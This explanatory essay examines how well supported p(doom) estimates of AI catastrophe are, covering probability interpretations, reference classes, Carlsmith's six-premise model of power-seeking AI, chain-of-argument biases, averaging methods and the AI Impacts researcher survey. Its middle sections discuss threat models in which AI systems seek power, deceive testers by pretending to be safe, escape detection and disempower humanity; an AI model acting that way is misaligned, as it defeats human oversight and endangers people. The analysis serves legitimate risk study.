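# How well supported are estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, and how do researchers and the public hold them?

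## What a probability of AI catastrophe states

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Figures published by researchers, company executives, forecasters and journalists cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, less than 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, more than 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such estimates influence funding to some extent. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and farm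 animal welfare, according to *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay critical of the practice.

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" came from a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler. In May 2009 he asked on LessWrong, a forum whose members try to reason with explicit probabilities, why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. He suggested attention-seeking and marketing as reasons, and said that the end of the world is probably the most repeated false prediction in history. In 2010 he advised readers not to consult an organisation about p(doom) if it wanted their money to save the world. It is unclear how the term spread from Tyler to the AI researchers who were using it by 2021. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly of the danger.

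### Frequencies, models and credences

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) distinguishes five meanings of "probability" and holds that none of them captures every legitimate use. For AI risk, readers need to know only what frequencies and credences are and what a model can add.

*A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, defines probability as a frequency: how often a property occurs within a reference class. Cosmos Institute gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to find that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the count. The figure applied to London children as a class, and a different class, such as the children of one rich parish, would have given a different figure.

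A model-derived probability is calculated from a mathematical description of a process. Election forecasters, for example, start with polls, add a realistic amount of error, simulate the vote many times and report the share of simulations each candidate wins. Cosmos Institute points out that during the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists fed hospital data into models and could then compare the results with actual deaths. A model-derived probability depends on the model's assumptions and deserves trust roughly in proportion to how accurate the model's predictions have been.

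A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It describes the believer's state of information. Philosophers use credences to model states of opinion, and they model learning as the updating of credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. The updating follows a rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% probability puts the odds at 1 to 9. If she then observes something with a likelihood ratio of 3, her odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

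Published AI risk figures are credences, or degrees of belief. There are no past cases of AI ending a civilisation to count, and no model of AI catastrophe has earned trust by predicting earlier ones. Grey and Segerie note that no standard method for calculating p(doom) exists, and that each figure reflects one person's judgement about when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will cope. Some people break the question into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, but each of those probabilities is a credence, so the product is one too. Television audiences may well not realise this. Cosmos Institute cites an investment strategist who told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50, and supposes that the average viewer took this for an estimate of how likely the event really is.

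A doctor's credence about one patient can draw on frequencies and tested models, and it can be well or badly informed. Cosmos Institute therefore goes too far when it argues that a credence only has to be consistent with the holder's other credences, so that a p(doom) cannot be wrong about the world and tells us nothing about it. But neither survival nor extinction would refute a single estimate of 30%. The same is true of a single forecast of rain, but a weather forecaster makes hundreds, and we can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days to which she gave a 30% chance. We have no such series for AI catastrophe, so any check has to be of the evidence and reasoning behind the number.

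### Four choices that change the number

Two figures can be compared only if they refer to the same event, and often they do not. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, found people using "p(doom)" for the probability of death within ten years, of death within two centuries and of death given that superintelligence exists, along with "like 10 other things". Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary between the figures it collects.

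One person's estimate can more than double depending on which outcome it covers. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models pursue the goals their developers intend, published a set of probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces. By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability |
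|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| of which: by systems that humans build | 15% |
| of which: later on, by systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| of which: because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| of which: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Only 11 of the 22 percentage points for takeover involve most people dying within that decade. Anyone compiling a list with one figure per person has to choose one of these estimates, and Grey and Segerie list 46%.

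Forecasting studies add another outcome, global catastrophe, which is an event that kills more than 10% of people within a few years. Humanity could recover from it, so it is a lower bar than extinction, yet a takeover in which nobody died would not count. (Grey and Segerie also draw a line at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected, which is a much looser test.)

Two people can give very different values of p(doom) even when their forecasts are similar. A reader's comment under King's post describes one speaker who says 90%, meaning disempowerment, and another who says 5%, meaning extinction. The second privately thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but worth accepting. They nearly agree on how likely disempowerment is, but their values differ on whether to accept it, and neither has mentioned this. People who give the same number may also expect different outcomes.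 In a discussion of *Taboo p(doom)*, a commenter imagines two such people. One expects machines to take humans apart for their atoms, and the other expects a slow loss of control in which everyone may live very well. They would plausibly want different things done.

The deadline matters because a later one can only raise the probability of the same event. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, it would come to about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. The constant rate is only an illustration, and a later deadline would still raise the probability if the yearly risk varied. One reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the view that today's language models will not lead to human-level AI, but that human-level AI will be hard to control once it comes. A person who thinks this can, without contradiction, give a high probability of doom before 2100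 and a low one before 2030. Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI exists, so his figures are not tied to a calendar date. The claim that spread in September 2026, of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, does specify both an outcome and a deadline.

A conditional estimate is a probability given some assumption, most often that somebody builds AI of a certain ability. The two kinds of figure are connected by a multiplication:

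P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI is built) × P(catastrophe, given that it is built)

Bengio told an interviewer in July 2023 that he put the probability of catastrophe at around 20%, based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade. If catastrophe could happen only in that case, his probability of catastrophe given human-level AI within a decade would be 40%. A reader who confused the two figures would be off by a factor of two, even though both reflect the same beliefs about AI.

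Finally, an estimate may or may not assume that society responds to the danger. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky objects to bare figures partly for this reason and asks for the probability of doom given a course of action. This assumption can change an estimate greatly. Christiano gave 15% for takeover by systems that humans build, but in the discussion of his post he raised this to about 50% on the assumption that nobody tries to prevent it. One LessWrong commenter gave a 7% probability that any human will be alive in a hundred years, and 98% if all AI research stopped at once. A popular compromise is to ask for p(doom) "if we build superintelligence soon" with present techniques, separately from the all-things-considered figure. A commenter under the Yudkowsky thread replies that developers will use the techniques of their own day, so the conditional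 figure may greatly overstate the risk, and that people will quote it as a forecast anyway. That seems right, and it is a reason to state the assumption every time.

### Size, evidence and resilience

Even when two people mean the same event and both say 10%, they may have very different evidence for that estimate. Their estimates may also differ in resilience, which is how little an estimate would change if new evidence came in.

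If one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another has never been tossed and may be weighted either way, the sensible credence in heads on the next toss is 50% for both. Ten heads in a row would then raise that credence to about 92% for the untested coin but only about 50.5% for the tested one. These figures assume that every possible weighting was equally likely before any tosses. The probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is then (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 for the untested coin and 511/1012 for the tested one.

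More evidence usually makes an estimate more resilient, but not always. If someone draws a coin without looking from a box that holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, the credence in heads is again 50%. The evidence for it is excellent, since anyone can count the coins in the box, yet a single toss will move it to 0 or 100%. An estimate can also be resilient with no evidence behind it, as when a man gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and refuses to watch any tosses.

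AI risk figures rarely come with information of this sort. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) assigned probabilities to eleven claims, after admitting that he had previously reached his figure mostly by feel. The decimals reflect his arithmetic but don't show how much the result would change if he revised his view of one claim, and he says he is not confident in the answer. *Are we locked into p(doom)* describes an attempt to lay out the whole case for doom as a tree of claims. The tree soon had more than a dozen nodes, which depended on questions such as what counts as a goal and whether an indifferent AI is misaligned. No experiment settles such questions, so an estimate that depends on them may stay the same for years without being well supported.

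A person's estimate also depends on what they count as evidence. In June 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his independent impression and 10 to 20% after taking other people's views into account. Both are his honest estimates, so quoting only one is misleading.

Some people say that their own estimates have low resilience. A LessWrong contributor who had lowered his estimate from 85% to 70% explained that he had thought hard about when advanced AI would arrive but felt much less settled about p(doom). His odds had fallen from 17:3 to 7:3, as if he had seen evidence about two and a half times as probable if humanity survives as if it does not. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declines to give a figure because he is not confident in his answer and thinks the habit of asking makes such numbers look more important than they are. Some formal systems replace the single number with a pair, called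 Belief and Plausibility, and represent thin evidence as a gap between them.

### Telling an estimate from a doctrinal commitment

The man who will not watch the coin has a view that resembles a doctrinal commitment, a belief that stays stable because of its role in a group or an identity and that evidence therefore hardly touches. From outside, his 50% looks exactly like the 50% of someone who has watched a thousand tosses. Four questions help to tell such people apart, and an observer can check the answers without reading anyone's mind:

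- Does the holder name evidence that would change the view?
- Has the view moved when such evidence came?
- Does dissent carry a social cost in the holder's group?
- Does the holder act on the view?

A commenter under the Yudkowsky thread proposes a good replacement for the usual question: "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" A useful answer describes something that could be observed before the catastrophe. "If we are all still here in 2100" doesn't help anyone who has to decide now. Someone whose credence is exactly 0% or 100% cannot give a useful answer, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them. Andreessen's 0%, taken literally, is a view that no observation could change. Most people who give such figures are presumably rounding, and it is easy to ask them.

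If seeing some result would raise a person's credence in catastrophe, then failing to see it must lower that credence at least a little, because today's figure has to be the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how probable each is. Someone who treats an AI system that deceives its testers as a sign of danger, and an honest one as a sign of better deception, breaks this rule, since no test result could reassure him. Someone who dismisses the risk makes the same mistake if he decides that AI systems that fail are too weak to be a threat and that those that succeed are clearly under their engineers' control. The rise and the fall need not be equal in size, and one proven deception may rightly count for much more than one clean test. It is also reasonable for a person's credence to stay the same if the evidence she said would change it has not yet appeared.

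Insiders complain most about the social penalties for dissent. Yudkowsky compares the role of the number to that of a "weird astrological sign". King calls the term a shibboleth and says that many people use a high figure to signal that they belong, though he labels his post complete speculation, informed by arguments on Twitter. Another commenter under the Yudkowsky thread dislikes how people with a high figure recommend ignoring those with a low one, and vice versa. These are all impressions, not measurements. Outsiders also apply pressure by using "doomer" as a term of derision. A careful thinker can stay careful in a circle that punishes dissent, but agreement within that circle is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

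Whether people act on a stated probability shows whether they believe it or are only repeating what they are expected to say. Devout people also act on their beliefs, so action alone doesn't show whether the probability is an estimate or a doctrine. A more useful test is whether they would act differently if the number were different. Someone who would do exactly the same at 10% and at 90% may be reasonable, since 10% could already justify everything she does, but she isn't using the figure to decide what to do, and arguing about its exact size serves no practical purpose.

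The answers to the four questions don't show whether a view is correct. A child taught never to eat a certain mushroom may be impossible to persuade otherwise, but she is right if the mushroom is deadly. A person may say what would change his estimate of 15%, revise it promptly and plan his career around it, even though he had no basis for choosing that number. One person may also hold different beliefs in different ways. A researcher may revise her date for superhuman AI with every new result, yet believe that such AI would be uncontrollable because everyone she respects believes it. Her colleague at another laboratory may believe it would be safe for the same kind of reason. It therefore makes more sense to ask the questions about each claim separately than about the person.

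## Estimates from past cases and from chains of argument

People who want to base a p(doom) on more than intuition can count past cases that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, or list the steps that would lead to catastrophe and estimate the probability of each. Forecasters like to begin by counting. The share of past cases that ended a certain way is called a base rate, and the set of cases is called a reference class. This method works well where the records are good. For example, scientists put the chance of a caldera-forming eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at about 1 in 14,000. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal compares that figure with the 5% that a modest person who knew nothing about volcanoes might offer.

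### What each reference class implies

No AI system has ended a civilisation, so people have taken base rates from very different sources. The percentages in the table below come from the rule used earlier for the coins, (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of cases and *h* is the number that ended in extinction.

| Reference class | Record | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | About 1 in 10,000 per century |
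| Economic revolutions | Agriculture and industry; no extinction | 25% |
| Mass killings, extrapolated from terrorism | More than 13,000 attacks in 50 years | 3 in a billion over 50 years |
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | More than 200, none correct | About 0.5% |
| Technologies whose own leading experts warned of extinction | Nuclear weapons; no extinction | 33% |

The species figure reflects asteroids, climate and competitors, but not technology that had yet to be built. Some writers therefore narrow the class to species that have to live beside a more intelligent one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out their argument. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, mainly because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be as careful about building smarter agents as chimpanzees should have been about building humans. Carlsmith finds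 this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas engineers control much of how an AI system is developed.

One common definition of transformative AI, given in 2016 by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) quotes him. Humanity came through both revolutions with a larger population. But with only two cases, most of the answer comes from the starting assumption. The rule gives 50% before any cases are counted, and two survivals only lower this to 25%.

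Extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction can produce very unreliable estimates, as titotal shows with terrorism. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks, and the death tolls followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths made an attack rarer by about the same factor. If the pattern continued up to the whole human population, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years would be 3 in a billion. But the data cover only about three factors of ten in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The slope of the power law also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Extrapolating from the largest recorded attacks to the whole population with those two slopes gives estimates that differ by a factor of about 30 billion.

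According to titotal, a similar line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, if there were enough deaths to draw one. It would describe only present systems, not the future ones that people worry about. Accidents are also a limited guide. As Carlsmith points out, nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system might work against the people trying to contain it.

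Failed predictions of the apocalypse are one class of past cases. An essay from the Social Science Research Council counts more than 200 entries in Wikipedia's list of predicted dates. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, uses a slightly different class, made up of claims that a godlike being may arrive soon and that humanity will enjoy heaven on earth if it has prepared and perish if it has not. Since every such claim so far has been wrong, he gives the next one close to zero weight. Surveys of experts in the community making the claim would not change his mind much, because relying on such people would have misled him in the past.

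Readers who replied to Briggs proposed comparison classes with worse outcomes. A physicist warning of atomic weapons in 1942, or an Aztec scout reporting strangers in giant boats in 1519, would have sounded just as far-fetched. Liam Robins, who estimated his p(doom) from eleven claims, objects that most earlier prophets knew little about the science of what they predicted. He would count only cases in which leading experts said their own field might cause human extinction, and the only one he finds besides AI is nuclear weapons. He also argues that any surviving record would show only failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would have lived to record a correct one. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can learn from having survived. Counting predictions of plagues, wars and invasions avoids this problem, because such disasters leave people alive to record them, and some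 of those predictions certainly came true.

The implied risks in the table differ by a factor of about a hundred million. Each estimate uses only one input specific to AI, the judgement that AI belongs in the class.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

Growiec and Prettner say there are "no historical precedents or even close analogies" from which to infer the probability of doom. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also start from the lack of precedents when they argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates.

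The usual reply is that every event is unique in some respect but still belongs to some class. Forecasters learn from past elections, even though no election repeats the candidates and issues of an earlier one. John Graunt estimated child mortality from London's death records, though no two of the children in them were alike. So the novelty of superhuman AI does not by itself rule out a base rate.

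This reply is correct, but it doesn't help the forecaster much. Elections resemble one another in the factors that decide them, and anyone can check this by using some elections to forecast others. With AI, people disagree about which resemblance matters. Those who see AI as a productive tool will compare it to the industrial revolution, while those who see it as a rival species will look at what happened to chimpanzees. Their choice of comparison already assumes much of what they wanted to learn from the base rate, which is whether AI will be more like a tool or a rival.

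A base rate can still be a reason for caution about one's own detailed stories, and Carlsmith uses it this way. His account of how AI might take over feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he has a background sense that such visions are generally wrong. He says he tried, hazily, to allow for this in his numbers.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Those numbers come from the best-known attempt to derive a probability of AI catastrophe step by step. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates searched two forums for models that gave a probability to each step and found eleven: Carlsmith's, and ten reviews that put other numbers into the same structure.

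Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy and made it public in April 2021. It concerns what he calls APS systems. They have *advanced* capability, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They *plan*, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They are also *strategically* aware, meaning their model represents fairly accurately what they would gain from having power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

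| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
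| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounds the result to 5%. He gives a 20% chance that the incentives are weak, mainly because collections of specialised programs, none of which plans or understands its situation, might be able to do most of the valuable work. He is least sure about the third premise. Developers will face liability and public anger if they release systems they can't vouch for, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. A system that passed the tests by pretending to be safe would need a particular pattern of incentives and would have to escape detection by people looking for that behaviour.

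On the fourth premise, he expects a good number of smaller incidents first, which might frighten people into acting. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still very far from the disempowerment of everybody, and he points out that serious accidents have led countries to cut back on nuclear power. He still gives the fifth premise 40%, because a world that has suffered that much damage has presumably failed to fix the underlying problem. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the last premise.

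In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note does not give new values for the six premises, so readers can't tell which had changed. Doubling either the third or the fifth premise, from 40% to 80%, would be enough, since it gives 10.3%. Doubling both gives 20.6%, and halving both gives 1.3%. When Carlsmith put his own low and high values into all six, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and what he happened to be thinking about. He calls it highly unstable, which in the terms used earlier means it has little resilience.

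Other people's estimates vary far more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, both reviewed the report and gave a probability for each of its six premises. Their probabilities never differed by more than a factor of five on any premise, and they nearly agreed on incentives, at 90% and 80%. But Kokotajlo gave the higher probability every time, so multiplying the six together produces 44% for him and 0.5% for Aschenbrenner. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%.

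This is both the main attraction of the method and a good reason to distrust its output. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner can see that they differ most on the fifth premise (95% against 20%), and can argue about whether people would be able to contain an AI system that had already done great damage. A single figure doesn't allow this. In *The Precipice* (2020), for example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk to humanity this century at about one in six, and Growiec and Prettner report that AI accounts for about ten percentage points of it. Ord defends the figure in prose and does not derive it from a chain of premises like Carlsmith's. Someone who accepts most of his reasoning but thinks that AI will be easy to contain can't work out how far to lower his one in ten. However, Ord's figure is not subject to the errors that come from multiplying probabilities.

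### How the number of steps changes the answer

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to titotal, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. One win can't disprove a 2% forecast, but Silver later accepted that his reasoning had been wrong. His mistake was most likely to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones would probably survive the later ones too. titotal still thinks Silver was right to consider the stages. Anyone who ignored them would have overrated earlier outsiders, such as Herman Cain, who led the polls for a while and then lost support.

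Critics say that the same thing happens to arguments about AI, and some call it the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith describes two ways it could bias his estimate. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The fifth premise, for instance, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite every warning, and someone who really pictured that world might give the premise much more than 40%. Second, people may be reluctant to assign 98% or 99% to any premise, in which case each extra premise lowers the product whether or not it describes a real obstacle.

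Growiec and Prettner unintentionally provide a good illustration. They use four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over the key decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI which starts out with good goals fails to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Doom can follow from bad goals at the start or from good goals that go wrong later, so

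P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With 50% for all four, which they call radical agnosticism, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25%, or about 19% in total. An agnostic who put 50% on each of Carlsmith's six premises would get 1.6%, and one who put 50% directly on doom would get 50%. All three agnostics know equally little, and their estimates differ only because they assigned probabilities to different numbers of claims.

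Carlsmith checked his estimate by redoing the calculation with three premises instead of six. He gave 65% to the arrival of APS systems, 35% to the difficulty of making them safe and 20% to a resulting catastrophe, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as he says himself, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he made the fair reply to critics that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must all be true. Someone who feels that catastrophe is 30% likely may never have noticed that it requires, among other things, that nobody responds well to a trillion-dollar disaster.

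Nate Soares of MIRI, another reviewer, argues that many things must go right for humanity to survive, rather than for catastrophe to occur. If humanity had to pass six tests to survive, with an 80% chance of passing each, it would survive only 26% of the time. Soares put the risk by 2070 at more than 77%. The arithmetic is no more biased toward his conclusion than toward Carlsmith's, and it doesn't resolve their disagreement, because they expect different outcomes if nobody does anything especially clever.

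There is some evidence about the size of the effect. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his overall estimate. Bates put a similar set of six questions to 42 people interested in AI risk and also asked them directly for the probability that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, supposing that somebody builds human-level AI. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives the averages:

| | All 42 respondents | The 14 who called themselves experts |
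|---|---|---|
| Product of the average answers to the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer to the direct question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The direct answers are a quarter to a third higher, as the critics would predict. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because the product of average answers usually differs from the average of each person's product. The gap may also be too small, because people who have just answered six questions may adjust their overall figure to match those answers. Even so, a bias of this size matters much less than the choice of inputs, which left Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates more than 80-fold apart.

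Another objection is that the chain leaves out some risks. The Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety, calls Carlsmith's 5% a lower bound because some risks fall outside his six claims. Carlsmith agrees, noting that somebody might release a dangerous system by accident or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive, and that a system that fell short of his definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI for terrible ends. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, gave 30% on Carlsmith's premises and 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

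These additional routes to disaster add risk, but they make 5% a lower bound only for someone who accepts Carlsmith's six probabilities. Thorstad doesn't accept them, and adding a few more routes would give him no reason to raise his estimate to near 5%.

Adding routes also makes it easier to reach similar totals in different ways. Growiec and Prettner get 19.5% from a scenario in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, with a substantial risk of disaster if it does. They get about 15% from a scenario in which AI has an 80% chance of taking over but would usually treat people well if it did. A government would presumably want to prepare for these scenarios differently. They made up the inputs as illustrations, and say that to their knowledge nobody has asked experts for these four probabilities.

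### Uncertainty about the steps

Carlsmith gives one number for each premise, although he is clearly unsure of them. This uncertainty has a surprising effect on a long chain. Suppose that catastrophe requires six independent steps, and that the true probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are then 64 equally likely combinations of probabilities.

| Steps with a true probability of 90% | Combinations (of 64) | Risk of catastrophe |
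|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | Less than 0.01% |

The average risk is about 1.6%, which is 50% to the sixth power. The median is about 0.07%, less than a twentieth of that. More than half of the average comes from the single combination in which every step is at 90%. High and low values don't cancel out, because one step at 10% limits the whole chain to 10% or less, however probable the other steps are.

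Bates applied the same idea to the survey answers, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why astronomers see no aliens. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. Bates's headline figure is 1.6%, which is a different kind of average from the one in the table above and matches it only by coincidence. Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and that the people surveyed overestimated the danger because they reason badly about long chains.

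The method depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent. If a common cause made all six steps in the example either 10% or 90% likely, the average risk would be 27% instead of 1.6%. One plausible common cause is that AI turns out to be hard to understand, which would probably make it harder to make safe, test and stop. Bates acknowledges the problem. The simulation makes it worse by combining a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the next, although people tend to be pessimistic or optimistic about several steps at once.

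### Which average should guide decisions

Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of probabilities, and converting the result back to a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was around 15%. A funder asking whether the risk is above or below 3% will get opposite answers from the two means.

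For a person who has to make one bet, the ordinary mean is the right one, because it equals her probability of catastrophe, which is the risk in each possible world multiplied by the chance of being in that world, added up over all the worlds. Bates argues that means mislead, using an example from the blogger Scott Alexander in which God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but nobody should be puzzled by an empty sky, since the coin may well have landed on none. The example shows that an average number of civilisations can mislead, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to an average of probabilities. If the coin decided between certain doom and certain safety, no possible world would have a 50% risk, yet 50% would be the right probability for anyone who hadn't seen the coin.

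The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are several people's opinions about one probability. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% and another gives 0.05%. Their ordinary mean is about 25%, and it would still be about 25% if the second forecaster lowered her estimate a hundredfold, so it barely reflects how low her estimate is. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 2.2%, which would fall if she lowered her estimate. However, this method can give one low answer too much weight, since a single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever everyone else thinks. Bates had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99% before calculating the mean, so an answer of 99.9% was treated as more certain than an answer of 100%.

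Much of the dispute comes from treating these two problems as one. The survey answers are opinions, but the simulation uses them as possible states of the world. The ordinary mean is the right average for possible states. There is a case for the geometric mean if the answers are competing estimates of one true value, but that interpretation doesn't support the claim that half of all worlds are nearly safe.

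Bates's practical advice holds either way. Most safety spending that was worth its cost before would still be worth it at 1.6%, and funders should pay for research that would show whether the risk is high or low. In the simulations, the best clue to the level of risk was whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over. This question is close to Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagreed most.

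The choice of average also accounts for much of the recent increase in Robins's p(doom), which he raised to 17.42% in August 2026. He gives his 2025 figure as 3.38%, although one copy of the earlier essay has 2.76% in its title. Both estimates start from a list of eleven claims by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on AI risk. Any one of the claims, such as that AGI is not coming soon, would get humanity out of trouble if it were true. Doom requires all eleven to be false, so this too is a chain. The chain alone gave Robins 37.5% in 2025 and 42.2% in 2026. The events of the year pushed him in both directions. AI systems had done things that they admitted were wrong, which made him doubt that intelligence brings moral goodness. But a series of smaller incidents had got people's attention, which made him more hopeful that they would notice a rogue system in time.

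In 2025 he had then cut the result by more than a factor of ten, on account of the long record of failed doomsday predictions, the low figures from superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and the apparent calm of AI developers and governments. He now thinks that this was a mistake. He has dropped the failed predictions and the calm, and he combines his own figure with a superforecaster median of 0.88%, to which he gives a weight of 60%:

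0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If Robins had cut the new figure by the same proportion as the old one, he would have got about 4%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from the change of method, as he says. The 0.88% is a forecast of global catastrophe by 2050, which is not quite what he means by doom. He calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and says he could have combined the two figures on a logarithmic scale instead. With the same weights, the geometric mean of the odds is about 5%.

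## Surveys of AI researchers

Robins eventually gave more weight to other people's forecasts than to his own chain of claims. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the largest source of risk estimates from people who work on AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who led all four rounds, explains the method in the group's *FAQ*.

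### Whom the survey reaches and what it asks

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading venues. In 2022 it wrote to authors from two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 replied. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50. About 15% of those invited replied, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, presents the results. It was released in January 2024 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

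Each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and concern AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ only in the specific cause and the deadline.

| Version | Cause | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | None |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
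| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" |

About half of the respondents got the general version. Everyone answered a separate question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would be for humans. The possible outcomes included an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction.

### Why the median and the mean differ

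In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general version, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026) put the same question to AI systems and reports, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

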